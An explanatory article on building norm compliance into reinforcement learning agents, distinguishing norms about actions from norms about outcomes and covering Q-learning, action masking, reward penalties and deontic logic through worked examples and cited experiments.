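# Norms about actions and norms about outcomes: what an agent must predict in order to comply

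## How a reinforcement learning agent chooses, and where a norm comes in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the situation that results and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and self-driving cars, and to fine-tune large language models.

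A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do or bring about, such as stopping at a red light or staying off private land. Reinforcement learning does not by itself make an agent follow norms. Agents trained this way put high reward above everything else, as Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler point out in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, so they quite often learn behaviour that violates human norms.

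How hard a norm is to add depends on what it is about. To apply "do not reverse in a one-way street", a checker needs only the current street and gear. "Do not end up on private land" is harder to apply if the turning that leads there comes several moves earlier, because this requires predicting where a move leads. Whether an agent can predict that depends on what it has stored, as a very small example shows.

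### A lane, a detour and a gate

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle on a road that runs through private property. The vehicle finds out that it may not proceed only when it reaches the property, so it has to turn back and find another route. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) makes the approach road one-way, so a vehicle that reaches the private stretch breaks one rule by going on and another by turning back.

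A delivery car at junction J can enter a one-way lane or take a detour. The lane runs through two points, L1 and L2, with a gate after L2. If the gate is open, with probability 0.9, the next move brings the car to its goal. If it is shut, with probability 0.1, the only way on is a private road that the car must not enter. The car cannot see the gate before making that move. The detour passes through seven points, D1 to D7, and always reaches the goal. The car loses one point per move, and the trip ends at the goal or on the private road.

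| From | Action | Leads to | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | take the lane | L1 | −1 |
| J | take the detour | D1 | −1 |
| L1 | drive on | L2 | −1 |
| L2 | drive on | goal (0.9) or private road (0.1) | −1 |
| D1 to D6 | drive on | the next point of the detour | −1 |
| D7 | drive on | goal | −1 |

The lane takes 3 moves and the detour takes 8. The agent gets no bonus for making the delivery, which is artificial but keeps the arithmetic short.

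### States, actions and values

The table describes a Markov decision process. Its *states* are the situations the agent can be in, here twelve positions. Each state has a list of available *actions*. The *transition probabilities*, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. Each move has a numerical reward.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this assumption does not reduce generality, since a designer can always enlarge the state to include the relevant past. Enlarging the state will matter for norms that depend on what has already happened.

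A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The car has a real choice only at J, so its policy is to take the lane, take the detour, or choose between them at random. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total of future rewards. Usually a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is fifteen steps away counts as 0.86, and with γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Every trip of the car ends within eight moves, so γ can be 1.

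The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s, given some policy for the later choices. If the agent had the correct action values for the best policy, it would only need to look up the values for its current state and take the action with the highest one. For the car at J, the correct values are −3 for the lane and −8 for the detour.

The agent does not start with these numbers. *Q-learning*, the best-known way of acquiring them, keeps a table with one entry for each state and action and corrects an entry after every move. If action a in state s brought reward r and led to state s′, the correction is:

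target = r + γ × (highest entry for any action in s′)

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (target − old Q(s, a))

The target is a revised estimate that combines the reward just received with the table's highest current estimate of the reward from the next state onwards. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves towards the target.

Suppose that after a few trips the table holds −1 for taking the lane at J and −2 for driving on at L1. The car takes the lane, loses a point and arrives at L1. The target is −1 + (−2) = −3. The old entry was −1, so the difference is −2, and with α = 0.5 the new entry becomes −1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −2. If the entry for L1 stays at −2, the next trips change the entry for the lane to −2.5, then −2.75, and so on towards −3.

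This calculation doesn't use the gate's probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, because the car samples the gate by driving. An event at the end of the lane takes three trips to affect the entry for J. The first trip changes the entry for L2, the second carries the change to L1, and the third carries it to J. Distant consequences can therefore come to influence an early choice, even though the method makes no explicit predictions.

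This kind of learning works only if the agent keeps trying different actions. A common method is to choose the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action with some small probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent picks the one that currently looks worse 5% of the time. An agent that experiments this way will also try actions that violate a norm unless something prevents it.

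### Learning with and without a model

A *model* is a description of the environment that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and usually the rewards too. Q-learning is *model-free* because it learns which actions are good without learning or using a model. Methods that adjust the policy directly are also model-free, and they may not keep a table of action values. *Model-based* methods use a model to choose actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides them into those that use a known model and those that learn one from data.

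The line between model-free and model-based methods is partly a convention. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call an algorithm model-free if it needs substantially less memory than the full model would. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, a table of action values has 4,000 entries, while a full table of transition probabilities has 4 million. Some model-free methods also store raw experience. A deep Q-network, which replaces the table of action values with a neural network, trains on a large store of recent moves but never estimates transition probabilities from them.

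Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a simple model-based learner. It counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and it keeps the average reward for each transition. It divides the counts to estimate the probability of each transition. Between moves, the learner uses these estimates to recompute its action values as many times as time allows.

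These methods assign a value even to an action the agent has never tried, but that value may reveal nothing about the action. Suppose a car has driven the detour many times and the lane never. The lane's entry in its Q-table is still the initial value the programmer chose. If that value was 0, the lane looks better than the detour, which has a value of −8, so the car will soon try the lane, even though the 0 isn't based on any information about it. A neural network extrapolates the value of an untried action from other cases, and the resulting estimate may be good or poor.

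A learned model generally does no better here. The learner in Poole and Mackworth's book adds a small "prior count" to every transition so that those it has not yet seen do not get probability zero. If the prior count is the same everywhere, the model assigns an untried action a probability of 1/12 of leading to each of the twelve positions, including the private road. The designer can improve on this by building in knowledge, for instance that some transitions are impossible, but then the knowledge comes from the designer. Only a model that is correct from the outset properly predicts the result of an untried action.

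The advantage of a learned model is the range of questions it can be used to answer. Chen and colleagues stress that an agent can often reuse one for new tasks without further interaction with the environment. If the car has driven the lane a few hundred times, the counts at L2 give a fair estimate of how often the trip ends on the private road, even if nobody thought to ask while the car was learning. Nobody can recover that estimate from the value −3, because the car loses three points on a trip through the lane whichever way it ends. A model-free learner could keep a second table for arrivals on the private road, but somebody would have to decide to keep it beforehand, or the car would have to learn it from new trips or a log of old ones.

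Model-based learners also tend to need less experience, but they use more computation and memory. For the basic case of finite tables, Chen and colleagues report that model-based algorithms reach the statistical optimum in all three of the data-collection settings they study, whereas standard Q-learning does not reach it in some regimes. It is still unknown whether any model-free method can match them throughout while still using less memory. The amount of experience needed matters especially for norms, because if the agent learns about the private road only by driving onto it, every useful example is a violation.

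### Where a norm can act

A task reward ranks behaviours from better to worse, while a norm classifies them as compliant or non-compliant, and the two need not be related. The car's reward is five points higher for the lane than for the detour, and this would be true even if the gate were always shut.

To apply the norm, a program has to recognise the private road as private. A state is only an index in a learner's table, so Neufeld uses a labelling function, which attaches to each state the statements that are true there ("on private land", "light is red"). Neufeld emphasises in the 2022 paper that translating a state for the norm checker requires only these labels and no learned model. Neufeld and colleagues concede that ready-made labels are a strong assumption for many real problems, and suggest that something like object detection in images could supply them. The labels describe where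 the car is but not where it will be in three moves.

Given labels, a norm can influence what the agent does through the list of available actions, the reward, or a plan.

A *filter* is a component that works on the list of actions. Neufeld's version, the normative supervisor, uses a theorem prover to check a trained agent's options in every new state and removes those that the norms forbid. The agent then takes the remaining action with the highest value. If the norms forbid every option, the supervisor allows the actions that conflict with the fewest rules. In the delivery car, a filter of this kind would remove neither option at J, because it checks only the present state and the proposed move, and both options begin on a public road. The car would then take the lane. At L2 the car has only one action left, and removing it would leave none. The filter would therefore have to intervene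 at J, where the labels show no violation.

One way to apply a norm is to subtract points from the reward for violations during training. Q-learning then carries the effect of these penalties back to earlier choices. Neufeld compared this with filtering in a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, with one ghost on a 5 by 3 grid. Eating the ghost earns extra points, but a norm forbids it. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

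| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Filter only | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0.0 |
| Changed reward only | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Changed reward and filter | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The filter alone stopped the violations but made the agent play very badly. The agent had learned to play a game in which eating ghosts was rewarded, and it kept choosing by those values after the filter removed that option. Changing the reward produced an agent that played well but still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. This is one very small game, so the effects may differ in size elsewhere. The reason the agent played badly with the filter is general, though. It learned nothing about the norm, so it could not plan its earlier moves around it.

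According to Neufeld, the agent ate the single ghost that accounts for the last figure in the table by accident, colliding with it just as the agent swallowed the pellet that makes ghosts edible. The ghost was not edible before that move, so a check of the present position found nothing wrong.

A norm can also be applied to a plan, if the agent or its designer has a model to plan with. A planner works out where each possible course of action leads before the agent acts, and can discard or mark down those that end badly. Neufeld mentions a method by Kasenberg and Scheutz that writes norms as formulas about sequences of states and finds the behaviour most likely to satisfy them. It assumes that the decision process is already known. Planning can also correct an agent that learned without a model. Adam and Eiter change a trained policy's decisions as little as possible to make it comply. They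 treat the search for those changes as a planning problem, which, as Neufeld and colleagues observe, requires an abstract model of the environment. In the car's case, the model would have to include the 0.1 probability at the gate. Either someone who knows the gate supplies that number, or the car estimates it from trips on which the gate was sometimes shut.

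## Deciding which kind of norm you have

A filter that checks only the present is enough for the one-way street but not for the private road, so it helps to find out early which kind each norm is.

You can tell whether a norm is about actions or outcomes by considering whether a checker could always give the right verdict on a proposed action from the present state and a record of everything that has happened so far. The checker has no information about the dynamics, that is, about the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a).

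A quick way to run the test is to keep everything up to the moment of choice the same and vary only what happens afterwards. Driving through a red light is a violation whether or not it causes a crash. But if the norm is "do not wake the baby", closing the same door with the same push can be a violation one evening and not the next, depending on whether the baby wakes.

### Definitions

An *action-local norm* is a set F of forbidden pairs (s, a). Taking action a in state s violates the norm exactly when (s, a) is in F, regardless of the next state. For the one-way street, F pairs every position in such a street with the action "reverse". Obligations fit the same form. For "stop at a red light", F pairs every state in which the light is red with every action except stopping.

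A *history-dependent norm* adds a memory state m, which holds whatever the norm requires the checker to remember. After each move a fixed rule u updates it:

new m = u(old m, s, a, s′)

The set F now contains triples, and the agent violates the norm when (s, m, a) is in F. For "do not leave the shop with goods you have not paid for", m is the list of unpaid items. The rule u uses s′, the state the move led to, but the agent has already reached that state by the next check. If the designer makes m part of the state, the norm becomes action-local. Norm automata, the small state machines used for deadlines, are a compact way to write u.

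An *outcome-dependent norm* has a set B of forbidden states. Suppose the agent takes an action at time t. Depending on how the norm is worded, that action leads to a violation if

- the next state, s(t+1), is in B;
- at least one of the next k states, s(t+1) to s(t+k), is in B;
- any later state at all is in B.

The number k is the horizon. For the delivery car, B contains only the private road. Taking the lane at J cannot violate the norm if the horizon is one or two steps, but it can if the horizon is three.

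Compliance with all three kinds of norm is easy to judge after the event. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) defines a norm as a function that takes a history of states and actions, including the final state, and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. Judging the complete history requires no prediction, but the agent has to choose before the history is complete.

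At that point the result may still depend on chance and on the agent's own later choices. The natural quantity is the *violation probability*:

pₖ(s, a) = the chance of reaching B within k steps after taking a in s, if later choices follow a stated policy

For the lane at J, p₁ and p₂ are 0 and p₃ is 0.1. The policy makes no difference because the car has no further choices. Somebody still has to decide how much risk the norm allows. The norm rules out the lane if it allows no risk, but not if it allows a probability of up to 0.2. This threshold is part of the norm, so even perfect knowledge of the environment would not supply it.

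The Travelling Merchant, a game Neufeld uses for testing, shows how the classification can go wrong. The merchant carries wood and ore across a map to a market, and a norm forbids being in areas where bandits attack. Neufeld counts a pair of a state and an action as a violation if something is obligatory and the theorem prover cannot show that it holds. A merchant in a bandit area is therefore in violation whatever it does next. A checker can report this correctly without a model of the dynamics, so the norm looks action-local.

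But the report comes too late, as it would for the car at L2, because every action on the merchant's list now involves the same violation. Neufeld calls this a deadlock. The test has to apply to the action that causes the violation, which here is the step into the area.

### Why outcome norms need prediction

Two hypothetical towns have the same streets, labels and private road, but the gate at the end of the lane is always open in Opentown and always shut in Shuttown. A car in each town has made twenty deliveries, all by the detour, so the two records are identical. Each car is now at J and proposes to take the lane. The norm forbids reaching the private road within three steps.

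A checker without knowledge of the dynamics is a function C(h, s, a) of the record h, the state s and the proposed action a. All three are the same in both towns, so C returns the same verdict in both. The right verdict is "allow" in Opentown and "forbid" in Shuttown, so C is wrong in one of them.

It makes no difference how sophisticated C is or how long it computes. The same proof works for any norm and any pair of environments that are identical up to the action, if one then enters B and the other does not. It doesn't work for an action-local or history-dependent norm, because the pair (s, a) or the triple (s, m, a) is in F in both towns or in neither.

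Choosing at random doesn't help either. If C forbids the lane with probability q, it is wrong with probability q in Opentown and 1 − q in Shuttown, so in at least one of the towns it is wrong with probability at least 1/2.

C can choose which mistake to make. A checker that forbids every action it cannot verify will never let the car onto the private road. In Opentown, the trip then takes eight moves instead of three. In a town where the car has no record, the checker would have to forbid the detour as well, and the car would stay at J.

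One reply is that the record may contain evidence about the gate. Suppose the car has driven the lane 300 times and always found the gate open. This practically rules out a gate that is shut one time in ten, which would be open on all 300 trips with a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. But a gate that is shut one time in a thousand would produce the same record 74% of the time. And a checker that uses the 300 trips is no longer ignorant of the dynamics, provided the gate keeps behaving as it has.

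The proof shows that a correct verdict requires information about what follows the action, but not what form that information must take. A full model would be enough, and an entry in a table of action values might be too, if the agent learned that entry while losing points for arriving on the private road. "Needs prediction" is therefore a weaker claim than "needs a model", though the two are easy to confuse.

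The proof also requires two possible environments in which the same action has different results. If the designer knows that "North" always moves a robot one square north and that nothing else in the garden moves, the action has the same result in every possible garden. The designer can then replace "do not enter the flower bed" with a list of squares beside the bed, each paired with the move that leads into it. The designer still had to predict where each move leads, but did so once, in advance, and wrote down the results.

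### The same norm in different vocabularies

Many ordinary verbs include a result in their meaning. For example, an agent has killed someone only if that person has died. *Reasoning about actions* (Lokhorst, 1996) goes further and analyses every English action sentence in terms of an agent and an effect. On that analysis, "kill" and "eat" name whatever the agent did that had the relevant result.

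If a programmer gives an agent an action called "eat", then "do not eat ghosts" can be action-local, because F can contain "eat" in every state where the food is a ghost. But in Pac-Man the actions are North, South, East and West. Whether "North" amounts to eating a ghost depends on where the ghost goes during the move and whether it is edible when Pac-Man meets it, so the same sentence now expresses an outcome-dependent norm.

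So a norm's class depends on the list of actions as well as the norm itself. To determine the class, you have to look at the rule that translates the agent's actions into the words of the norm. Legal theorists and logicians call a rule of the form "in context C, X counts as Y" a *constitutive* or *counts-as* norm. In the merchant game, unloading the goods counts as negotiating if bandits are attacking. This translation uses only the present state and the action, so a norm about negotiating stays action-local when the designer restates it in terms of unloading.

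*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives a shoplifting example in which taking an item and leaving the store without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the manager. At the door, the taking and the failure to pay are in the past, so translating "leave" into "steal" requires a record of them. This makes "do not steal" history-dependent. Translating "North" into "eat" requires the next state, which a record cannot replace.

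Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan explicitly include the result in their prohibitions. An agent violates one only if it takes a prohibited type of action and the resulting state meets a specified condition. In their game, an agent may not move to a square that has apples on it and lies in someone else's territory. Looking at the square beforehand usually shows whether the move is allowed, but apples grow back and other players eat them, so the square can change during the move. The agents therefore plan with a model of the environment and the other players, which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan assume is reasonably accurate.

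If the program can issue an "eat" command and the ghost can still slip away, the command is only an attempt. A norm against attempts is action-local, but a norm against ghosts being eaten is not, because the agent must predict whether an attempt will succeed. "Do not shoot at anyone" and "do not kill anyone" differ in the same way. A robot's designer can define an action called "put the glass down safely" and treat unsafe handling as choosing the wrong command, but whoever programs the arm still has to predict whether the glass will tip over.

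### Hidden facts about the present

A cashier who must not sell alcohol to anyone under 18 often can't tell how old a customer is and has to guess, which can feel like prediction. As in the two-towns argument, if two customers look the same but one is 17 and the other is 18, a checker given only their appearance will be wrong about one of them.

However, the customers already differ in age before the sale, and nothing that happens afterwards can change whether the sale complied with the norm. The cashier can settle the question by asking for an identity card, and even a perfect prediction of the future would not help. The test gives the checker the full present state, including the customer's age, so the norm is action-local. The cashier lacks an observation of that state. A software agent is in a similar position if it is about to delete a file and cannot see that it is the only copy.

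Some cases involve both kinds of ignorance. The probability of 0.1 at the gate is compatible with two different situations. In one, somebody has already shut the gate when the car is at J. A camera would then remove the checker's uncertainty, as long as the checker also knows that a shut gate leaves only the private road. In the other, a random timer shuts the gate as the car approaches, and no camera at J would help. The transition table is the same in both situations, so a designer who has only the table can't tell whether to buy a camera.

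Even with the camera the norm remains outcome-dependent. Somebody has to know where the lane leads.

### Ought to do and ought to be

Philosophers have long drawn a similar distinction in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Georg Henrik von Wright, one of its founders, at first held that acts are what can be obligatory or forbidden. *How deontic logic ought to be* (Goranko, 2020) recounts his later move to a logic in which these terms apply to propositions, which shifted the focus from what one *ought to do* to what *ought to be* the case.

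*A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions* (Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the distinction with examples from university life. "No smoking" and "teachers must not disclose a student's file to a third party" are norms on actions. "No food in laboratories" and "no more than four persons in a lift" are norms on states, since they don't specify the acts that would bring in the food or the fifth person. Criminal law also contains norms on states, such as the ban on possessing certain drugs.

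This division is close to the one between norms that need prediction and norms that don't, but the two sometimes differ. A teacher who leaves a student's file on a café table has disclosed it only if somebody reads it. This makes "do not disclose" outcome-dependent if the available actions are things like putting down a folder. It is worded as a norm on actions, so the wording of a norm is only a hint about its class.

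John-Jules Meyer proposed a definition in 1988 that seems to make the whole distinction disappear. Looking back on it in 2019, Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, gives it as

Fα = [α]V

Here Fα means that action α is forbidden, V means that a violation has occurred, and [α]V means that V holds after α is performed. An action is permitted if it is not forbidden, and obligatory if refraining from it is forbidden. Meyer adapted the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, and Ju and van Eijck report in *To Do Something Else* that it may go back to Leibniz. If forbidden actions are simply those followed by a violation, then every norm about actions is a norm about outcomes, and a checker would apparently always have to predict outcomes.

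It would not, because V can come to hold in different ways. In the case of smoking, V holds afterwards because of the act itself. The rule that switches V on looks only at the present state and the action:

V holds in the next state exactly when (s, a) is in F

A checker can evaluate [a]V from this rule without knowing anything else about the next state. For the private road the rule is different:

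V holds in the next state exactly when s′ is in B

To evaluate [a]V now, the checker has to know what a leads to. Meyer's formula looks the same in both cases because it leaves out the rule for V, which is where the need for prediction comes from.

One can also translate in the opposite direction. Given the dynamics P, a norm that tolerates no risk at the next step is equivalent to a set of forbidden pairs:

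F_P = all pairs (s, a) for which P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s′ in B

The set changes with P, even though the norm looks action-local in this form. The pair "L2, drive on" is in the set in Shuttown but not in Opentown. Either kind of norm can therefore be written in the form of the other, but the distinction still holds because only one of the two translations requires knowing the dynamics.

Logicians have mostly kept both kinds of norm. *An integrated system for ought-to-be and ought-to-do constraints*, by d'Altan, Meyer and Wieringa, expresses both in one system without reducing either to the other. Meyer reports that one can prove in the combined system that earlier informal attempts at a reduction were mistaken.

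Some of the objections to Meyer's definition also apply to a filter that removes every action leading to a forbidden state. Kulicki and colleagues consider a person with an overdue debt. The person is already in a forbidden state, so paying taxes, giving a neighbour flowers and even repaying part of the debt all lead to a state in which a debt is overdue. The definition therefore forbids all three. An agent with such a filter would have no actions left after any violation that it could not put right in a single move.

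Kulicki and colleagues prefer a weaker link. They colour acceptable states and transitions green and unacceptable ones red, and require a transition to be red if it leads from a green state to a red one. This constraint doesn't apply when the agent starts in a red state, so it can't settle one of their own examples, in which a person owes £20,000, has £10,000 in cash and can either buy a car or pay off half the debt. Both choices lead from one red state to another, so the constraint doesn't require either to be red. Kulicki and colleagues therefore use conditional norms to say that the person should pay off half the debt.

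They also describe a building contractor who must work safely and finish by a deadline. Working safely may lead to a finished building or a missed deadline. The constraint colours the transition to the missed deadline red and the other one green, although both begin with the same action. The contractor can choose to work safely, but cannot choose which transition follows. At the moment of choice, a checker can use a colour that depends on the result only if the checker can also estimate how likely each result is.

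Meyer's definition has a related weakness when outcomes are uncertain. It forbids an action α only if [α]V holds, meaning that every possible result of α is a violation. Driving on at L2 ends on the private road only one time in ten, so the definition permits it, and would still permit it if the gate were shut 99 times in 100. An agent in an uncertain environment needs a definition that instead forbids an action when the probability of a violation exceeds some threshold.

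The original definition covers only the state in which an action ends, not what happens on the way. Ju and van Eijck repeat Ron van der Meyden's objection that, under this definition, killing the president is forbidden, but killing the president and then surrendering to the police may not be. In their own version, an action is forbidden if every way of performing it leads to a bad state at some point. The definition of outcome-dependent norms given above likewise covers every step up to the horizon. A planner that checks only where a route ends would approve a short cut across private land.

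### Eight everyday norms

The table assumes that the agent can choose the acts the norms mention, such as smoking, selling or borrowing. Some entries would change if the agent had a different list of actions to choose from.

| Norm | Kind | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do not smoke in this room | action-local | the place and the action |
| Do not sell alcohol to anyone under 18 | action-local, with a hidden fact | the customer's age |
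| Do not take goods out of a shop without paying | history-dependent | a record of items taken and paid for |
| Return the book within two weeks | mixed: history-dependent and outcome-dependent | the date of the loan, and whether today's plans leave time to return the book |
| No more than four people in the lift | outcome-dependent, next step | who is in the lift and who is about to step in |
| Do not wake the baby | outcome-dependent, within a few steps | how far the noise carries and what it does to the baby |
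| Do not borrow money you will be unable to repay | outcome-dependent, up to the date of repayment | future income and expenses |
| Do not drive dangerously | mixed: action-local and outcome-dependent | the driver's present conduct, and what could follow from it |

The lift's four-person limit is a borderline case. If people enter one at a time and nobody else moves, each can comply by counting those already inside, and the action-local norm "do not step in when there are four people inside" has the same effect. But if two people can step in from different sides at once, each has to predict what the other will do.

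Checking whether a borrower is complying with the rule about the library book takes different information at different times. On the last day, if the book is still out, a record of what the borrower did is enough, because any action other than returning the book is a breach. A borrower who flies out on day two for a three-week holiday, leaving the book at home, has not yet broken the rule. To object to the flight, a checker has to predict that the borrower will not be back in time.

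"Do not drive dangerously" is harder to classify. It forbids driving that makes a collision likely, whether or not one happens. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend without hitting anything has still driven dangerously. This makes the norm look action-local, but the probability of a collision depends on the dynamics. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed, each 60 metres behind a stationary lorry, and one needs 40 metres to stop while the other needs 80. A checker that receives only the speed and the distance must give both the same verdict, and it will be wrong about one of them.

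A designer can avoid this problem for part of the norm by listing conduct that always counts as dangerous, such as overtaking on a blind bend or reading messages at the wheel. The list is action-local, and a filter can apply it straight away. The filter is right whenever it forbids something on the list, but it can miss dangerous conduct that isn't listed, such as following too closely on ice.

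## Enforcing a norm about actions with a filter

Once a designer has written the list F of forbidden pairs, a filter can enforce it by *action masking*. Before each move, the filter checks each available action against F and removes the forbidden ones, and the agent's policy chooses among the rest. Permission rules that stop a language-model agent from using certain tools work in much the same way.

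Suppose a car arrives at a crossroads, C, where a sign forbids left turns. The table gives the car's current values for three actions. It also gives the probabilities of the same actions for a second car, whose neural network outputs probabilities instead of values.

| Action at C | Allowed? | Action value | Probability before masking | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn left | no | −2 | 0.5 | 0 |
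| turn right | yes | −4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| straight on | yes | −6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

### Masking action values

Without the filter, the first car would turn left, because −2 is the highest value. The filter removes that option, so the car turns right. Its random exploratory moves have to come from the shortened list too, or it would still turn left now and then.

The filter also belongs in the learning rule. Suppose that one move earlier, at B, the car can either drive to C or take a bypass with a value of −4. The ordinary Q-learning target for driving to C is −1 + (−2) = −3, so C looks better than the bypass. But the −2 belongs to the left turn, which the filter will not let the car make. The car drives to C, has to turn right and loses five points in all. The remedy is to change one word in the target:

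target = r + γ × (highest entry for any *allowed* action in s′)

This gives −1 + (−4) = −5, and the car takes the bypass. Without this change, more driving would not correct the mistake. If the filter is on from the start, the car never turns left at C, so the entry for that turn keeps whatever value the programmer gave it.

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to prove that filtering only the agent's choices can lead to a poor policy. The best route earns 3 points but is unsafe. An agent that filters only its choices earns 1 point, while an agent that also filters the target finds a safe route worth 2. The Pac-Man agent that played badly with a filter had the same problem.

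Kalweit and colleagues also tested both versions on lane changes in a traffic simulator, training them on the same 500,000 recorded moves. The agent that filtered only its choices did not change lanes in any training run. The agent that also applied the filter in the target kept every rule at every step and drove close to the desired speed.

An action may be forbidden on one visit and allowed on the next, for instance because of a temporary sign. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) shows that Q-learning still works if the chance of each action being available depends only on the present state. In the paper's example, an agent can earn half a point per move by staying where it is, or half a point by moving to a second place, where an action worth a full point is available with probability p. If that action is unavailable, the agent earns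 nothing on the way back. Moving is better only if p is above 0.5, but an agent whose values ignore availability always moves. If the filter also removes unavailable actions from the Q-learning target, the agent learns from experience how often the action is available, without a model.

### Masking probabilities

For the second car, the filter sets the probability of a left turn to zero and divides the other two by their sum, 0.5:

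masked π(a | s) = π(a | s) ÷ (sum of π(b | s) over all allowed actions b)

The network outputs a score for each action, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Programmers usually replace a forbidden action's score with a huge negative number, such as −100 million, which makes the action's probability practically zero.

Learning has to use the masked probabilities as well. When a move turns out well, a policy-gradient method raises the score of the chosen action and lowers the others. If the car turned right, the unmasked probabilities would change the scores in the proportions +0.7 for right, −0.5 for left and −0.2 for straight on. With the masked probabilities, the proportions are +0.4, 0 and −0.4. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved that this second update is the correct gradient for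 the masked policy. They also trained an agent that used the mask to choose moves but not to learn. On their largest map, it took 49% of its training time to reach the target score, compared with 18% for an agent that used the mask for both.

### Compliance from the first move

Because the filter removes every action that F forbids, the agent complies with an action-local norm regardless of what it has learned. This holds even for a model-free agent on the first move of training, when all its value estimates are still guesses.

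The filter also keeps the car compliant after the rule changes. If the town bans right turns at C too, somebody adds one pair to F, and the car complies on its next visit without retraining. It may not drive well at first, though, because its older estimates are still based on being able to turn right there. It may keep choosing routes through C until new trips correct those estimates.

Penalties have neither advantage, because the agent has to break a rule before it can learn from the penalty. An article on AIhub describes normative restraining bolts, a method that penalizes an agent for violations. The designer has to set the penalties by trial and error, and the agent needs retraining whenever the norms change.

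Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in a small strategy game, where agents had to select a unit and send it to collect resources. Masked agents reached the target return of 40 on all four map sizes. Agents with penalties reached it only on the smallest map with a penalty of 0.01 per invalid action. With a penalty of 1, they earned nothing even there. On the three larger maps, no penalty produced an average return above 1.

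These are rules of a game, and breaking them achieves nothing. But a norm often forbids something that earns reward, such as eating the ghost, so the penalty also has to outweigh that reward. This probably makes the penalty even harder to set.

### What the agent does not learn

A drawback of the zero in the masked update is that the car's network gets no training signal about left turns at C, so it doesn't learn to avoid them. If the filter fails, the car may well turn left there.

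When Huang and Ontañón switched the mask off after training, their agents still collected some resources, with returns between 17 and 34. They took this as a sign that useful behaviour survives. But compliance was poor on the largest map, where the agents selected an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps.

In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) report that their best masked agent in Craftax, a dungeon game with 43 actions, scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it. Whoever deploys an agent trained behind a filter therefore has to deploy the filter too.

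Training without a mask has its own drawback, because it can suppress an action even where the action is useful. In most places in Craftax, "descend" does nothing useful, so training lowers the score the network gives it. Because one network handles all states, the score also falls at staircases that the agent has not yet reached. The chance that an unmasked agent would descend while standing on a staircase fell from about 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames. Similarly, a car that loses points for reversing in one-way streets might become less likely to reverse out of a parking space.

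As a compromise, Zabounidis and colleagues train with the true mask and give the network an extra output that learns to predict it. With the predicted mask, the agent scored 43.2, which preserves most of the performance. But their predictor was right only 99% of the time, so compliance is no longer guaranteed. An agent trained without any mask scored slightly higher, at 43.9.

### Reading the situation and covering the actions

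A filter with a perfect list still fails if it misreads the situation. If a camera misses the sign at C, the filter looks up the wrong state and leaves the left turn on the list.

Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a filter on agents that had to learn to read their situation. The agents solved puzzles such as Sudoku, in one version from images of handwritten digits. The designers supplied the rules, for example that a number must not already be in the same row or column, but not a reliable description of the board. The agents learned to read the board from feedback on whether a move had led to a violation, so training involved some violations. Depending on the puzzle, between 0.1% and 6.1% of training episodes contained at least one, compared with 15% to 100% for an ordinary learner without the filter.

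The list also has to cover what the agent can actually do, and gaps are easy to overlook. In Huang and Ontañón's game, an action has eight components, including which unit acts, what it does and in which direction. Their mask covered only two of these components, so the agents could still issue invalid commands.

If an action is a number, such as a steering angle, the filter cannot test every possibility separately. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, suggest rescaling the agent's whole range to fit the allowed range. If a car can steer between −30 and 30 degrees but only −10 to 10 is allowed, a choice of 15 becomes 5. Their method requires both ranges to have the same centre, so it can exclude allowed actions. A filter can instead replace a forbidden action with an allowed one after the agent chooses it. In the paper's tests with a simulated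 drone, replacement worked better on average than rescaling, and neither method led to a violation.

### Learning the list from demonstrations

An agent can learn F instead of relying on a designer to write it. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little had an agent do this by watching others in a simulated supermarket. Their learner is very cautious and forbids any action that the demonstrators never take in a given state. If they always take the same action there, that action is obligatory, and if they take different actions, all of those are permitted.

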